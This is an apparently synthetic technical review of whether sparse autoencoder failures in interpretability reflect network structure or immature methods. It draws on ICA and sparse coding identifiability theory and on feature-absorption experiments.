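# Whether Sparse Dictionary Failures Reflect Model Structure or Immature Methods

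## How sparse dictionaries work and what counts as a failure

Sparse dictionary learning describes data as sums of a few elements from a large learned collection. Researchers apply it to a neural network's internal numbers as the network processes text or images, hoping that each element will match something a person can name, such as French text or a line of computer code. The best-known version is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal numbers from a handful of active units. Since 2023 it has been a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks compute their outputs.

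SAEs have produced millions of units with recognizable meanings from large language models. But two dictionaries for the same network can differ, a single concept can be split across several units, and every dictionary so far has failed to capture some of the network's activity. Some researchers blame the methods, which have been used this way for only a few years, while others think networks lack the structure the methods look for.

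### What a transformer holds at each layer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. The list has several hundred to many thousands of entries, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

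A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes a weight for each token so far and brings in a weighted mix of information from their activations. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, passes each value through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. A neuron is a hidden unit that outputs one of the values in the longer list.

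Attention and the MLPs each add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activation after any layer as the token's initial vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added up to that point.

The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs. Researchers therefore have to look for meaningful directions in the residual stream, while in the MLP it is natural to start by reading individual neurons. Those who did so soon found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton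 and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit, the feature direction. It treats an activation as a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present: x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …. A feature here is a property of the input that the network itself is hypothesized to represent. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts take this form, from a weak one, in which only some do. They find good support for the weak version and enough counterexamples to reject the strong one as a universal law.

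If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a space could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. Superposition is the storage of more features than that by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case puts three features in a plane:

```
      d2
        \
         \
          o--------- d1
         /
        /
      d3
```

The three arrows have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU turns this into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct pair, but at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the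 same as when no feature is present. The false signal that one feature produces in the reading of another is called interference, and the scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

At least very small networks find such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When all five features were equally important and each was present 5 percent of the time, the network kept them all, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon.

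When features outnumber dimensions, how well they can be recovered depends on the readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variation in both, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each. They also warn against treating polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition, because features at right angles to each other also produce such neurons if their directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

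Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. The prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on one feature and about 0.7 if it fires on two. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires on two, even though no directions overlap. This matters because polysemantic neurons were the original reason for building dictionaries.

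### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Suppose superposition does hold. The task is then to find the directions, without knowing in advance what any of them stands for, and to work out which few are in use on each token. An SAE does both at once:

```
f    = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec f + b
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i
```

The input x is one activation. The encoder, in the first line, subtracts a learned offset b and compares the result with each row of the matrix W_enc, which usually has many more rows than x has entries. The numbers in b_enc act as thresholds, and the ReLU sets every comparison that falls short to zero. The result is f, a long list of mostly zeros whose entries are called latents. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each active latent by its own column of W_dec, adds up these scaled columns and adds b back. The columns of W_dec make up the dictionary.

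Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second is λ times the sum of the latents, so a higher λ makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

Designers want to control L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because it stays flat under small adjustments and then jumps, so training penalizes the sum of the latents instead, which is known as the L1 penalty. This penalty makes the SAE understate the strength of every feature it finds. If a latent has exactly the right direction, a true strength of a and a value of f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty, and it is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Training could also avoid the penalty by making the latents tiny and the dictionary columns long, so the standard recipe fixes the columns at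 length 1.

Later designs control L0 more directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest across a batch of n tokens, so complicated tokens can use more than k latents and simple ones fewer. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero when it falls below its learned threshold. They penalize L0 itself, using an approximate gradient to train through the discontinuity at the threshold.

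The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

A transcoder is trained much like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents therefore describe what the layer computes, whereas an SAE's latents describe what is present at one place in the model. Cross-layer transcoders extend this to the outputs of many layers.

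### The reported failures

A low loss does not show that a dictionary is any good. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could rebuild every activation perfectly, simply by having a latent for every place an activation can fall, and it would reveal no structure whatever. Failure has to mean a mismatch between the latents and the features of the network. Nobody has a list of a real network's features to check against, so researchers go by symptoms:

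- Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values produce partly different dictionaries.
- In feature splitting, a broad latent gives way to several narrower ones as the dictionary grows; a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three and then many more in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues.
- In feature absorption, a general latent goes silent on cases that a more specific one has taken over, so that, in an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a latent for female names stops firing on "Lily" once another latent specializes in it.
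- Part of every activation remains unexplained, even with very large dictionaries.
- Some concepts lie along a curve or surface in activation space, a feature manifold, which separate directions can only approximate piece by piece.
- Some concepts and computations extend over several layers, while an ordinary SAE sees one layer at a time.
- Practical gains have fallen short of early hopes, and in 2025 Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority.

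Researchers disagree about whether all of these count as failures. Splitting is a defect if there is one correct level of detail. Bricken and colleagues saw some benefit in it, since a small dictionary could then serve as a summary of a large one.

### Five explanations

The most hopeful explanation is that the methods are immature: a network has a definite set of features, and today's dictionaries are too small or optimize the wrong quantity. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of features, which smaller ones cover more coarsely, and they expected much of the remaining work to be engineering. Later work has focused more on the loss than on size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting and absorption from the optimal solution to the sparse objective. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a pair of latents,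 that both the L1 penalty and TopK favor splitting and absorption over the correct decomposition when the two reconstruct equally well. It proposes adding a loss term that compares different samples in a batch. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, are another attempt to improve the training method.

Networks may instead lack a sparse linear basis, meaning that their activations are not, or not mostly, sums of a few fixed directions. Curved concepts and dense activity, in which many things are present at once, are obvious candidates for the remaining structure. Gao and colleagues found a hint of this when they plotted reconstruction error against dictionary size. The fit to their results was much better with a constant term, an error that remains however large the dictionary gets. They suggested that this error might come from other kinds of structure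 or from noise.

A more philosophical position is that features depend on the observer. There may be many good ways to divide up the same activations, and the choice depends on the purpose and the level of detail. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged early on that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They left the question open, though they thought the recurrence of similar latents in different models pointed toward the first view.

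Others argue that activations are the wrong thing to decompose, because they show only what a layer held on one input. The weights, the network's learned parameters, determine what it would do on any input. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights into parts, only a few of which are needed on any one input. Shi and colleagues provide some theoretical motivation by distinguishing between storing features and computing new ones. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them. A dictionary could get the stored features right without explaining the computation.

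The newest challenge to sparse dictionaries is the claim that neurons were an adequate basis all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of tangled neurons and that ordinary architectural problems caused most of the tangling. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write rather than what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026) finds in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models use a smaller share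 of their neurons per token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

### What each explanation predicts

Four tests provide evidence on whether dictionary failures come from the model's structure or from immature methods. The first compares dictionaries from separate training runs by pairing each latent with its closest match. The second enlarges the dictionary to see whether the latents and the reconstruction error stabilize. The third uses artificial data with planted features in place of the network's activations. In the fourth, researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers on it, and measure how much worse the network's predictions become.

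| Explanation | Agreement between runs | Growth in dictionary size | Synthetic data with known features | Replacement by the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature methods | Partial now, rising as objectives and training improve | Splitting stops once every feature has a latent; the remainder shrinks toward zero | Better methods recover the planted features | The damage shrinks toward nothing |
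| No sparse linear basis | Stays partial, above all for curved concepts | Splitting goes on; some remainder stays | Success on sparse linear data, failure on curved or dense data | The damage falls, then levels off |
| Features relative to an observer | High only between runs that share data, size and objective | Each size gives a usable description, and none is final | Recovery only where the objective happens to favor the planted description | Quite different dictionaries do equally well |
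| Weights are the right object | Weight components agree; agreement between activation dictionaries may reflect only the data | Latents multiply with the variety of the data, while the number of weight components levels off | In networks with known mechanisms, weight methods find them and activation dictionaries can miss them | Predictions can survive on familiar text although the steps differ |
| Neurons already adequate | Disagreement is a by-product of training a second model; the neurons stay put | Extra latents subdivide what neurons already show | Success proves little, because the planted superposition may be absent from real networks | Keeping a small share of the neurons does as well, with no reconstruction needed |

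Poor agreement between runs fits nearly every row, so a single measurement of it does little to distinguish between them. Good agreement can also mislead, because a method with a consistent bias would produce the same artifact twice, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledged. Trends are more informative, particularly how agreement and the remainder change when the dictionary grows or the objective changes.

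The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict of the replacement test. Measured against setting the activation to zero, the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 preserves 98.2 percent of performance. Gao and colleagues thought this baseline far too lenient, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. They instead compared GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place to a language model that predicts equally well, and found that training such a model would take 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

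Tests on synthetic data involve no real network, so a failure there is evidence against the method alone. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 fits to a known artificial dictionary in which the SAE never recovered the full set, despite near-perfect reconstruction. A success would be weaker evidence, because the artificial data satisfy the assumptions about sparsity and linearity that are in question for real networks.

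The five explanations can also hold together, each for a different part of the same network. This makes the immature-methods explanation hard to refute by experiment, because its defenders can blame any single bad result on a design that later work will improve. The explanation is easier to support or refute where someone has worked out the best solution to a given objective. If that solution itself splits and absorbs features, more data and longer training will not help, and any improvement would have to come from a different objective.

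## What sparse coding and independent component analysis showed about learned bases

Long before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model, researchers in statistics and neuroscience were trying to separate mixtures into hidden components, such as single voices in microphone recordings, brain activity in sensor readings, and edges in photographs. Much of their theory concerns identifiability, which means that the data allow only one decomposition of the assumed kind, up to the order and scale of its parts. Without identifiability, two training runs can disagree even if both worked correctly, and more data or longer training will not resolve the disagreement.

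### Independent sources and the Gaussian exception

Independent component analysis (ICA) describes a list of measurements x as x = As, where s is a list of unknown sources and A is an unknown matrix that mixes them. Its main assumption is that the sources are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the problem with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on where the people and microphones are. ICA has to recover both voices without knowing the weights.

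Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, as does reordering the sources and their columns together. "Unique" therefore always means unique apart from order and scale, including sign.

In their worked example, each of two sources is uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, so a plot of s₁ against s₂ fills a square. The mixture is x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂, and its points fill a parallelogram. Changing only s₁ moves a point in the direction (2, 2), and changing only s₂ moves it in the direction (3, 1). These directions are the columns of the mixing matrix A, and the edges of the parallelogram run along them. Anyone with enough points can therefore infer A from the shape of the cloud without observing the sources.

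If both sources now follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, the density of the pair is (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the center. The cloud is therefore round, with no edges or corners. Mixing turns it into an ellipse. One can stretch the ellipse back into a circle, but one can't tell how far to rotate the circle, because every rotation fits equally well.

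For example, a 45-degree rotation replaces the sources with t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. If the sources are Gaussian, t₁ and t₂ are also independent and explain the data just as well. If the sources are uniform, t₁ reaches its maximum of √6 only when both sources are at their own maximum, and then t₂ has to be 0. Knowing t₁ therefore gives information about t₂, so the two are not independent.

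*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) established that, in general, the sources can be recovered only if at most one is Gaussian. A single Gaussian source is still recoverable because once the other sources' directions are determined, only one direction is left for it. The standard theorem also assumes that there are as many sources as measurements and that the matrix A is invertible.

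ICA algorithms use the same fact. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the algorithms look for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. One measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable, −1.2 for each uniform source in the example, and −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture, so its absolute value is largest along the true sources.

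Sparse sources have positive kurtosis because they are near zero most of the time and occasionally large. This favors dictionary methods, since a feature that is absent from most tokens is far from Gaussian. But if part of an activation comes from features that are always on, with independent Gaussian strengths, no method that uses only the distribution of activations can find their directions, however large the dictionary.

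### More directions than dimensions

Under superposition, A has more columns than rows, so x = As has infinitely many solutions for s even when A is known exactly. Sparse coding chooses the one with the fewest nonzero entries.

A solution is sparser than every other if it has fewer nonzero entries than half the spark of the matrix A. The spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them with nonzero weights gives zero. Donoho and Elad published this result in 2003, and *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews it. Two different solutions of the same equation differ by a nonzero vector that A turns into zero, and any such vector has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. The two solutions together must therefore have at least that many nonzero entries,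 so if one has fewer than half the spark, the other has more than half.

The three arrows that store three features in a plane have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. Features 1 and 2 together at strength 1 give the same point as feature 3 alone at strength −1, which is a sparser but wrong explanation. An SAE can't produce this particular explanation because its latents can't be negative. In larger spaces, the guarantee can cover many more features. The spark of a matrix with n rows can be as high as n + 1, and random matrices reach that value, so in exact arithmetic the guarantee could cover up to n/2 active features.

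Dictionary learning is harder, because A is unknown too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, begin with the easy case where only one feature is active at a time. Every sample then lies on a line through the origin, with one line per feature, so one sample per feature is enough to read off the directions.

Suppose two features, with directions d₁ and d₂, always occur together at equal strength. All their samples then lie on a single line in the direction d₁ + d₂, so the separate directions cannot be recovered from the data. If the features' relative strengths vary, the samples spread over a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane reproduce them exactly. Requiring positive strengths rules out some pairs, but any pair that encloses the samples still works.

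Other combinations resolve the ambiguity. If feature 1 sometimes occurs with feature 2 and sometimes with feature 3, the samples fill two planes that cross in a line along feature 1. Hillar and Sommer's proof extends this argument to any number of active features. Suppose each sample has k active features and any 2k columns of the dictionary are linearly independent. Given k + 1 random samples from every combination of k features, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the samples with k active units must match the original up to order and scale.

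The number of samples needed is k + 1 times the number of ways to choose k features from m. That is 14,850 samples for 100 features with 2 active, and about 3 × 10²⁴ for 1,000 features with 10 active. Bricken and colleagues trained on fewer than 10¹⁰ activations.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that the data do not need every combination. It is enough, roughly, that the combinations containing a given feature have nothing else in common, and that the data include plenty of samples of each. Imagine nine features in a three-by-three grid, where each sample uses a whole row or a whole column:

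```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

Feature 5 is the only feature shared by the middle row and the middle column. Every other feature is likewise the only one shared by its row and column, so the six rows and columns can suffice in place of all 84 possible combinations. Two features that always occur together violate the condition, since every combination that contains one also contains the other.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise, and the error in the recovered dictionary grows in proportion to it. The guarantee weakens if the dictionary is too large. In the grid example, each extra column reduces the number of original columns guaranteed to be recovered by one, so a dictionary of eleven columns is sure to contain at least seven of the original nine.

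These theorems assume that each activation is a linear sum of feature directions with at most a little noise, that few enough features are active at once, and that features occur in enough different combinations. Nobody can yet confirm these assumptions for a language model. Even for a known dictionary, checking the condition on its columns is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments in which learning succeeded with much less data than their bounds require. Language may well offer enough combinations to separate many features, while others, such as a first name and surname that nearly always appear together, remain inseparable.

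The theorems describe which solutions exist, but Hillar and Sommer leave open whether a learning algorithm will reach one. The theorems are also harder to apply to SAEs, which leave a sizable reconstruction error and compute their latents in one step instead of searching for the sparsest code. In 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg added a further uniqueness theorem that bears on agreement between training runs.

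### One set of data with two correct answers

Even when a theorem guarantees a unique answer, the answer depends on the theorem's assumptions, as a very small data set can show. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) uses four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), to explain how two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. These variables are dependent because x₂ must be 0 when x₁ is 1.

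Sparse coding with two directions and one active unit per sample returns the horizontal and vertical axes, since every point lies on one of them and no other pair of directions has this property. ICA returns the diagonals instead. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates are always 1/√2 or −1/√2, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the coordinates are independent. They are also not Gaussian, so by Comon's theorem no other pair of directions gives independent coordinates.

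Both bases reconstruct the data perfectly, and each is unique by its own standard. The points alone don't favor either, because they could come from a process that picks one of two axes and then a sign, or from two separate yes-or-no properties, such as whether a verb is singular and whether it is in the past tense. Rerunning either algorithm would give the same basis every time, so agreement between runs can't decide between them. That would require knowing something about how the points arose or what later computation does with them.

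### Nonlinear mixtures and side information

ICA and sparse coding both assume that the sources add up linearly. If an unknown nonlinear function mixes them instead, x = f(s), their independence is not enough to recover them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews the proof for the general case.

The rotation problem explains much of the difficulty. Two independent sources can each be made to follow the same bell curve by stretching them unevenly. Plotted together, they then form a round cloud, and rotating it by any angle gives two coordinates that are still independent. Linear ICA rules out this stretching, but nonlinear methods allow it, so every nonlinear mixture can be separated into independent components in infinitely many ways that still mix the true sources.

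One can build independent components even for data that had none. Replacing each x₁ with its percentile, and each x₂ with its percentile among samples with the same x₁, gives two independent values for any data that vary continuously. Starting with x₂ instead generally gives a different pair.

Later work restored uniqueness by adding information about each sample. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume an extra observed variable u, such as the time of the measurement or the recent history of the signal. The sources need to be independent only once u is given:

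```
log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + q₂(s₂, u) + …
```

Two Gaussian sources whose strengths change over time show why this helps. While both are equally strong, the data cloud is round and any rotation gives independent coordinates. When source 1 becomes stronger, the cloud stretches along that source's axis, so only the true axes give independent coordinates in both periods.

Hyvärinen and colleagues learn the sources by training a classifier to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u comes from another sample. The classifier can succeed only by representing how x changes with u. Under suitable conditions, that representation contains the sources, though the scale of each may be reshaped. One condition is that the sources vary enough with u to be separated.

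*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes two common choices of u. Samples from the same time frame can share a value of u, or u can be a second view of the same underlying sources, with some random disturbance. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* develops the case of several views.

A standard SAE treats each activation as a separate sample and ignores the neighboring tokens and other layers, which are plausible candidates for the auxiliary variable u. If networks store some concepts in curved form, enlarging the dictionary will not make their description unique, but a method that uses this extra information might.

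### Natural images and the visual cortex

The best-known success of learned bases came from natural images. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code that represented each small image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns, with few large weights. An SAE uses the same idea but computes the weights differently. The learned patterns were small striped patches that differed in position, angle and stripe width. Simple cells, neurons in the mammalian primary visual cortex, respond to similar patterns. Bell and Sejnowski, in *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, then found similar filters using a form of ICA, which optimizes for independence instead of sparseness.

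Methods that only remove correlations, such as principal component analysis (PCA), do not produce oriented filters. Garfinkle and Hillar note that the striped patterns appear across many algorithms and image collections, which suggests that they may in some sense be canonical. The learned features could also be compared with the recorded behavior of real neurons, and such a check from outside the data is unusual.

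The learned filters matched simple cells only partly. In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) measured the shapes that simple cells in macaques respond to. Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out with distance from a center, described both the cells and the learned filters well. But the filters from ICA and sparse coding had more stripes than the cells' shapes. Neither method produced filters like the cells, common in monkeys, that respond to coarse patterns at a wide range of angles.

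In 2007, Rehn and Sommer obtained a more realistic variety of filter shapes from a network that keeps few neurons active. A better objective repaired at least part of the mismatch, as defenders of sparse dictionaries would hope. This also means that the earlier shapes reflected the objective as well as the images. Without Ringach's measurements, researchers would have had little reason to prefer one set of striped filters to the other.

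Networks that learn similar dictionaries can still respond differently to the same input. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compares three networks trained on one million image patches: a linear autoencoder closely related to ICA, a sparse autoencoder, and a sparse coding network whose units compete with one another. All three learned oriented, Gabor-like filters, but the units of the sparse coding network responded more selectively to particular angles. Units that each apply one linear filter and a simple nonlinearity cannot be as selective as some monkey cells. SAE encoders have this form, so their latents may respond too broadly even when the dictionary columns are right. Olshausen and Field had discussed this kind of competition in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), which considers codes with more patterns than dimensions. These patterns overlap,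 so how active each should be depends on which others are active.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, questioned why the filters should be oriented. A popular explanation was that oriented filters remove redundancy from images, letting the brain encode them more efficiently. Earlier estimates of this benefit over simpler methods ranged from almost nothing to more than 100 percent. With more careful measures, Eichhorn and colleagues found that ICA's oriented filters had only a small advantage over methods that merely remove correlations.

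They also fitted the image data with a spherically symmetric distribution, the many-dimensional counterpart of the round cloud. It has only two parameters and no preferred axes, but it described the images better than the model behind ICA. Natural images do have structure beyond simple correlations, but most of it does not lie along the directions that ICA returns. The filters were recognizable, which made those directions look more important than they were, and recognizable latents in a language model's dictionary could mislead in the same way.

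A learned dictionary can also look meaningless when the code has captured real structure. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers multiplied image patches of 16 by 16 pixels by a random matrix that halved their size, then learned a sparse code from the result. The dictionary columns looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated each unit's activity with the original patches, the familiar striped patterns returned. This is reassuring for work on the residual stream, where a direction is just a list of numbers and researchers have to interpret a latent by the inputs that activate it.

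### Components that depend on one another

Real data seldom consist of strictly independent parts, and Hyvärinen explains that a linear method can't make them independent. Two components are independent only if every nonlinear function of one is uncorrelated with every nonlinear function of the other, and a matrix has far too few adjustable numbers to achieve this for arbitrary data. ICA returns a full set of components anyway. They are often useful, and Hyvärinen judges the method fairly robust to some violations of independence, but the output alone does not show whether the data fit the ICA model.

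In a common form of dependence, two uncorrelated components tend to be strong at the same moments, so their squares are correlated. For example, a high-contrast region of a photograph drives many edge filters at once. Subspace and topographic ICA model this dependence by treating each component as a product sᵢ = vᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is an independent signal and vᵢ sets how active the component is. In subspace ICA, components within a group share related activity levels, and different groups are independent. Topographic ICA arranges the components on a two-dimensional grid, and the dependence fades with distance.

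If the distribution within a group of components depends only on their total activity, it has the same rotational symmetry as a pair of Gaussian sources. The data then determine the group's subspace but not the axes inside it, so two runs could return quite different individual components while finding the same groups. A comparison of single latents would show a failure even though the runs had found the same structure, which is one reason to compare groups of latents in language models as well.

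### Rerunning the algorithm

Brain researchers ran into unstable components early. Hyvärinen complains that scientists often report ICA components without any validation, and asks whether an algorithm could have produced the same components from pure noise. He separates two sources of error. The sample may be too small or too noisy to determine the components, which researchers can test by resampling the data. The algorithm may also stop at a poor local solution, since most ICA algorithms start from a random point and improve step by step. Researchers can test for this by running the algorithm many times from different starting points.

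ICASSO, which Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito published in 2004 for neuroimaging data, combines both checks. The program runs ICA many times and pools the components. Each run returns them in an arbitrary order, so the program measures the absolute correlation between every pair and clusters similar components. It then plots the clusters in two dimensions. A compact, isolated cluster with a member from nearly every run indicates a component worth taking seriously, while a loose cluster indicates one that depends on chance. Comparing SAE dictionaries by closest match follows much the same logic.

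Even two random sets of directions will contain some similar pairs, so a close match needs a baseline. Hyvärinen describes a test that provides one by comparing components estimated separately from different data sets, such as recordings from different people. Its null hypothesis is that, once the correlations are gone, the remaining rotation in each data set is completely random. The test computes how similar the best matches would be by chance, which gives a p-value for every component.

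Passing this test shows only that a component recurs. The diagonal axes in the four-point example would form perfect clusters in ICASSO and recur in any number of fresh samples, whether or not two separate properties had produced the data.

Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment that gives stronger reason to believe the components ICA finds. A person sat in a brain scanner with 122 magnetic sensors, blinked, moved their eyes from side to side and clenched their teeth for up to 20 seconds. The researchers also placed a digital watch one meter from the scanner's helmet. Given only the sensor signals, ICA returned separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the watch, along with two for the jaw muscles. The researchers had reason to believe the watch component because they had put the watch there themselves.

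## How the sparsity objective merges, splits and absorbs features

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model's activations, but they can build small data sets with features they choose and calculate the loss by hand. In some of these examples, the correct dictionary has a higher loss than a wrong one, so better optimization makes the result worse.

### Why a general latent goes silent

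Suppose a network stores two features, a parent and a child, along orthogonal unit vectors p and c. The parent might be "starts with S" and the child "the word short". The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is p when the parent occurs alone and p + c when both occur. The correct dictionary has one latent for each direction.

If the child latent's direction changes to (p + c)/√2, it reconstructs p + c exactly by itself at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The parent latent must then be zero on this input, because otherwise the reconstruction would contain p twice.

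| Activation | Correct dictionary | Altered dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| p | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 0 |
| p + c | parent 1, child 1 (sum 2, L0 2) | parent 0, child 1.41 (sum 1.41, L0 1) |

An ordinary encoder can produce the altered pattern. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, its activation is 1 on p and 0 on p + c. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the altered one is sparser. If the parent occurs on 25 percent of tokens and the child on 5 percent, the altered dictionary lowers the average activation sum from 0.30 to 0.27 and the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25.

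Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this failure "feature absorption" and produced it with the same frequencies. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million artificial activations built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent latent stopped firing whenever the child feature was present, and the child latent's direction became a mixture of both features.

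Real features vary in strength, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the parent has strength a and the child a smaller strength b, the altered dictionary reconstructs the input with the parent latent at a − b and the child latent at 1.41b. These activations still sum to less than a + b, so the L1 penalty rewards partial absorption. L0 now falls only if the SAE's reconstruction is less accurate.

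### First letters in a real model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real network using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labeled activations, and looked for the matching latent in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. No SAE's letter latents classified words as well as the probes did.

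One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, yet it did not fire on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe direction from the latent. The model was therefore using "starts with S" on a word where the dictionary's main latent for it was off, so the fault is in the dictionary.

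Their absorption rate generalizes this case. They find the latents that together track a letter, adding latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. A word counts as absorbed if another latent affects the answer far more than the rest and points at least slightly along the probe direction. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

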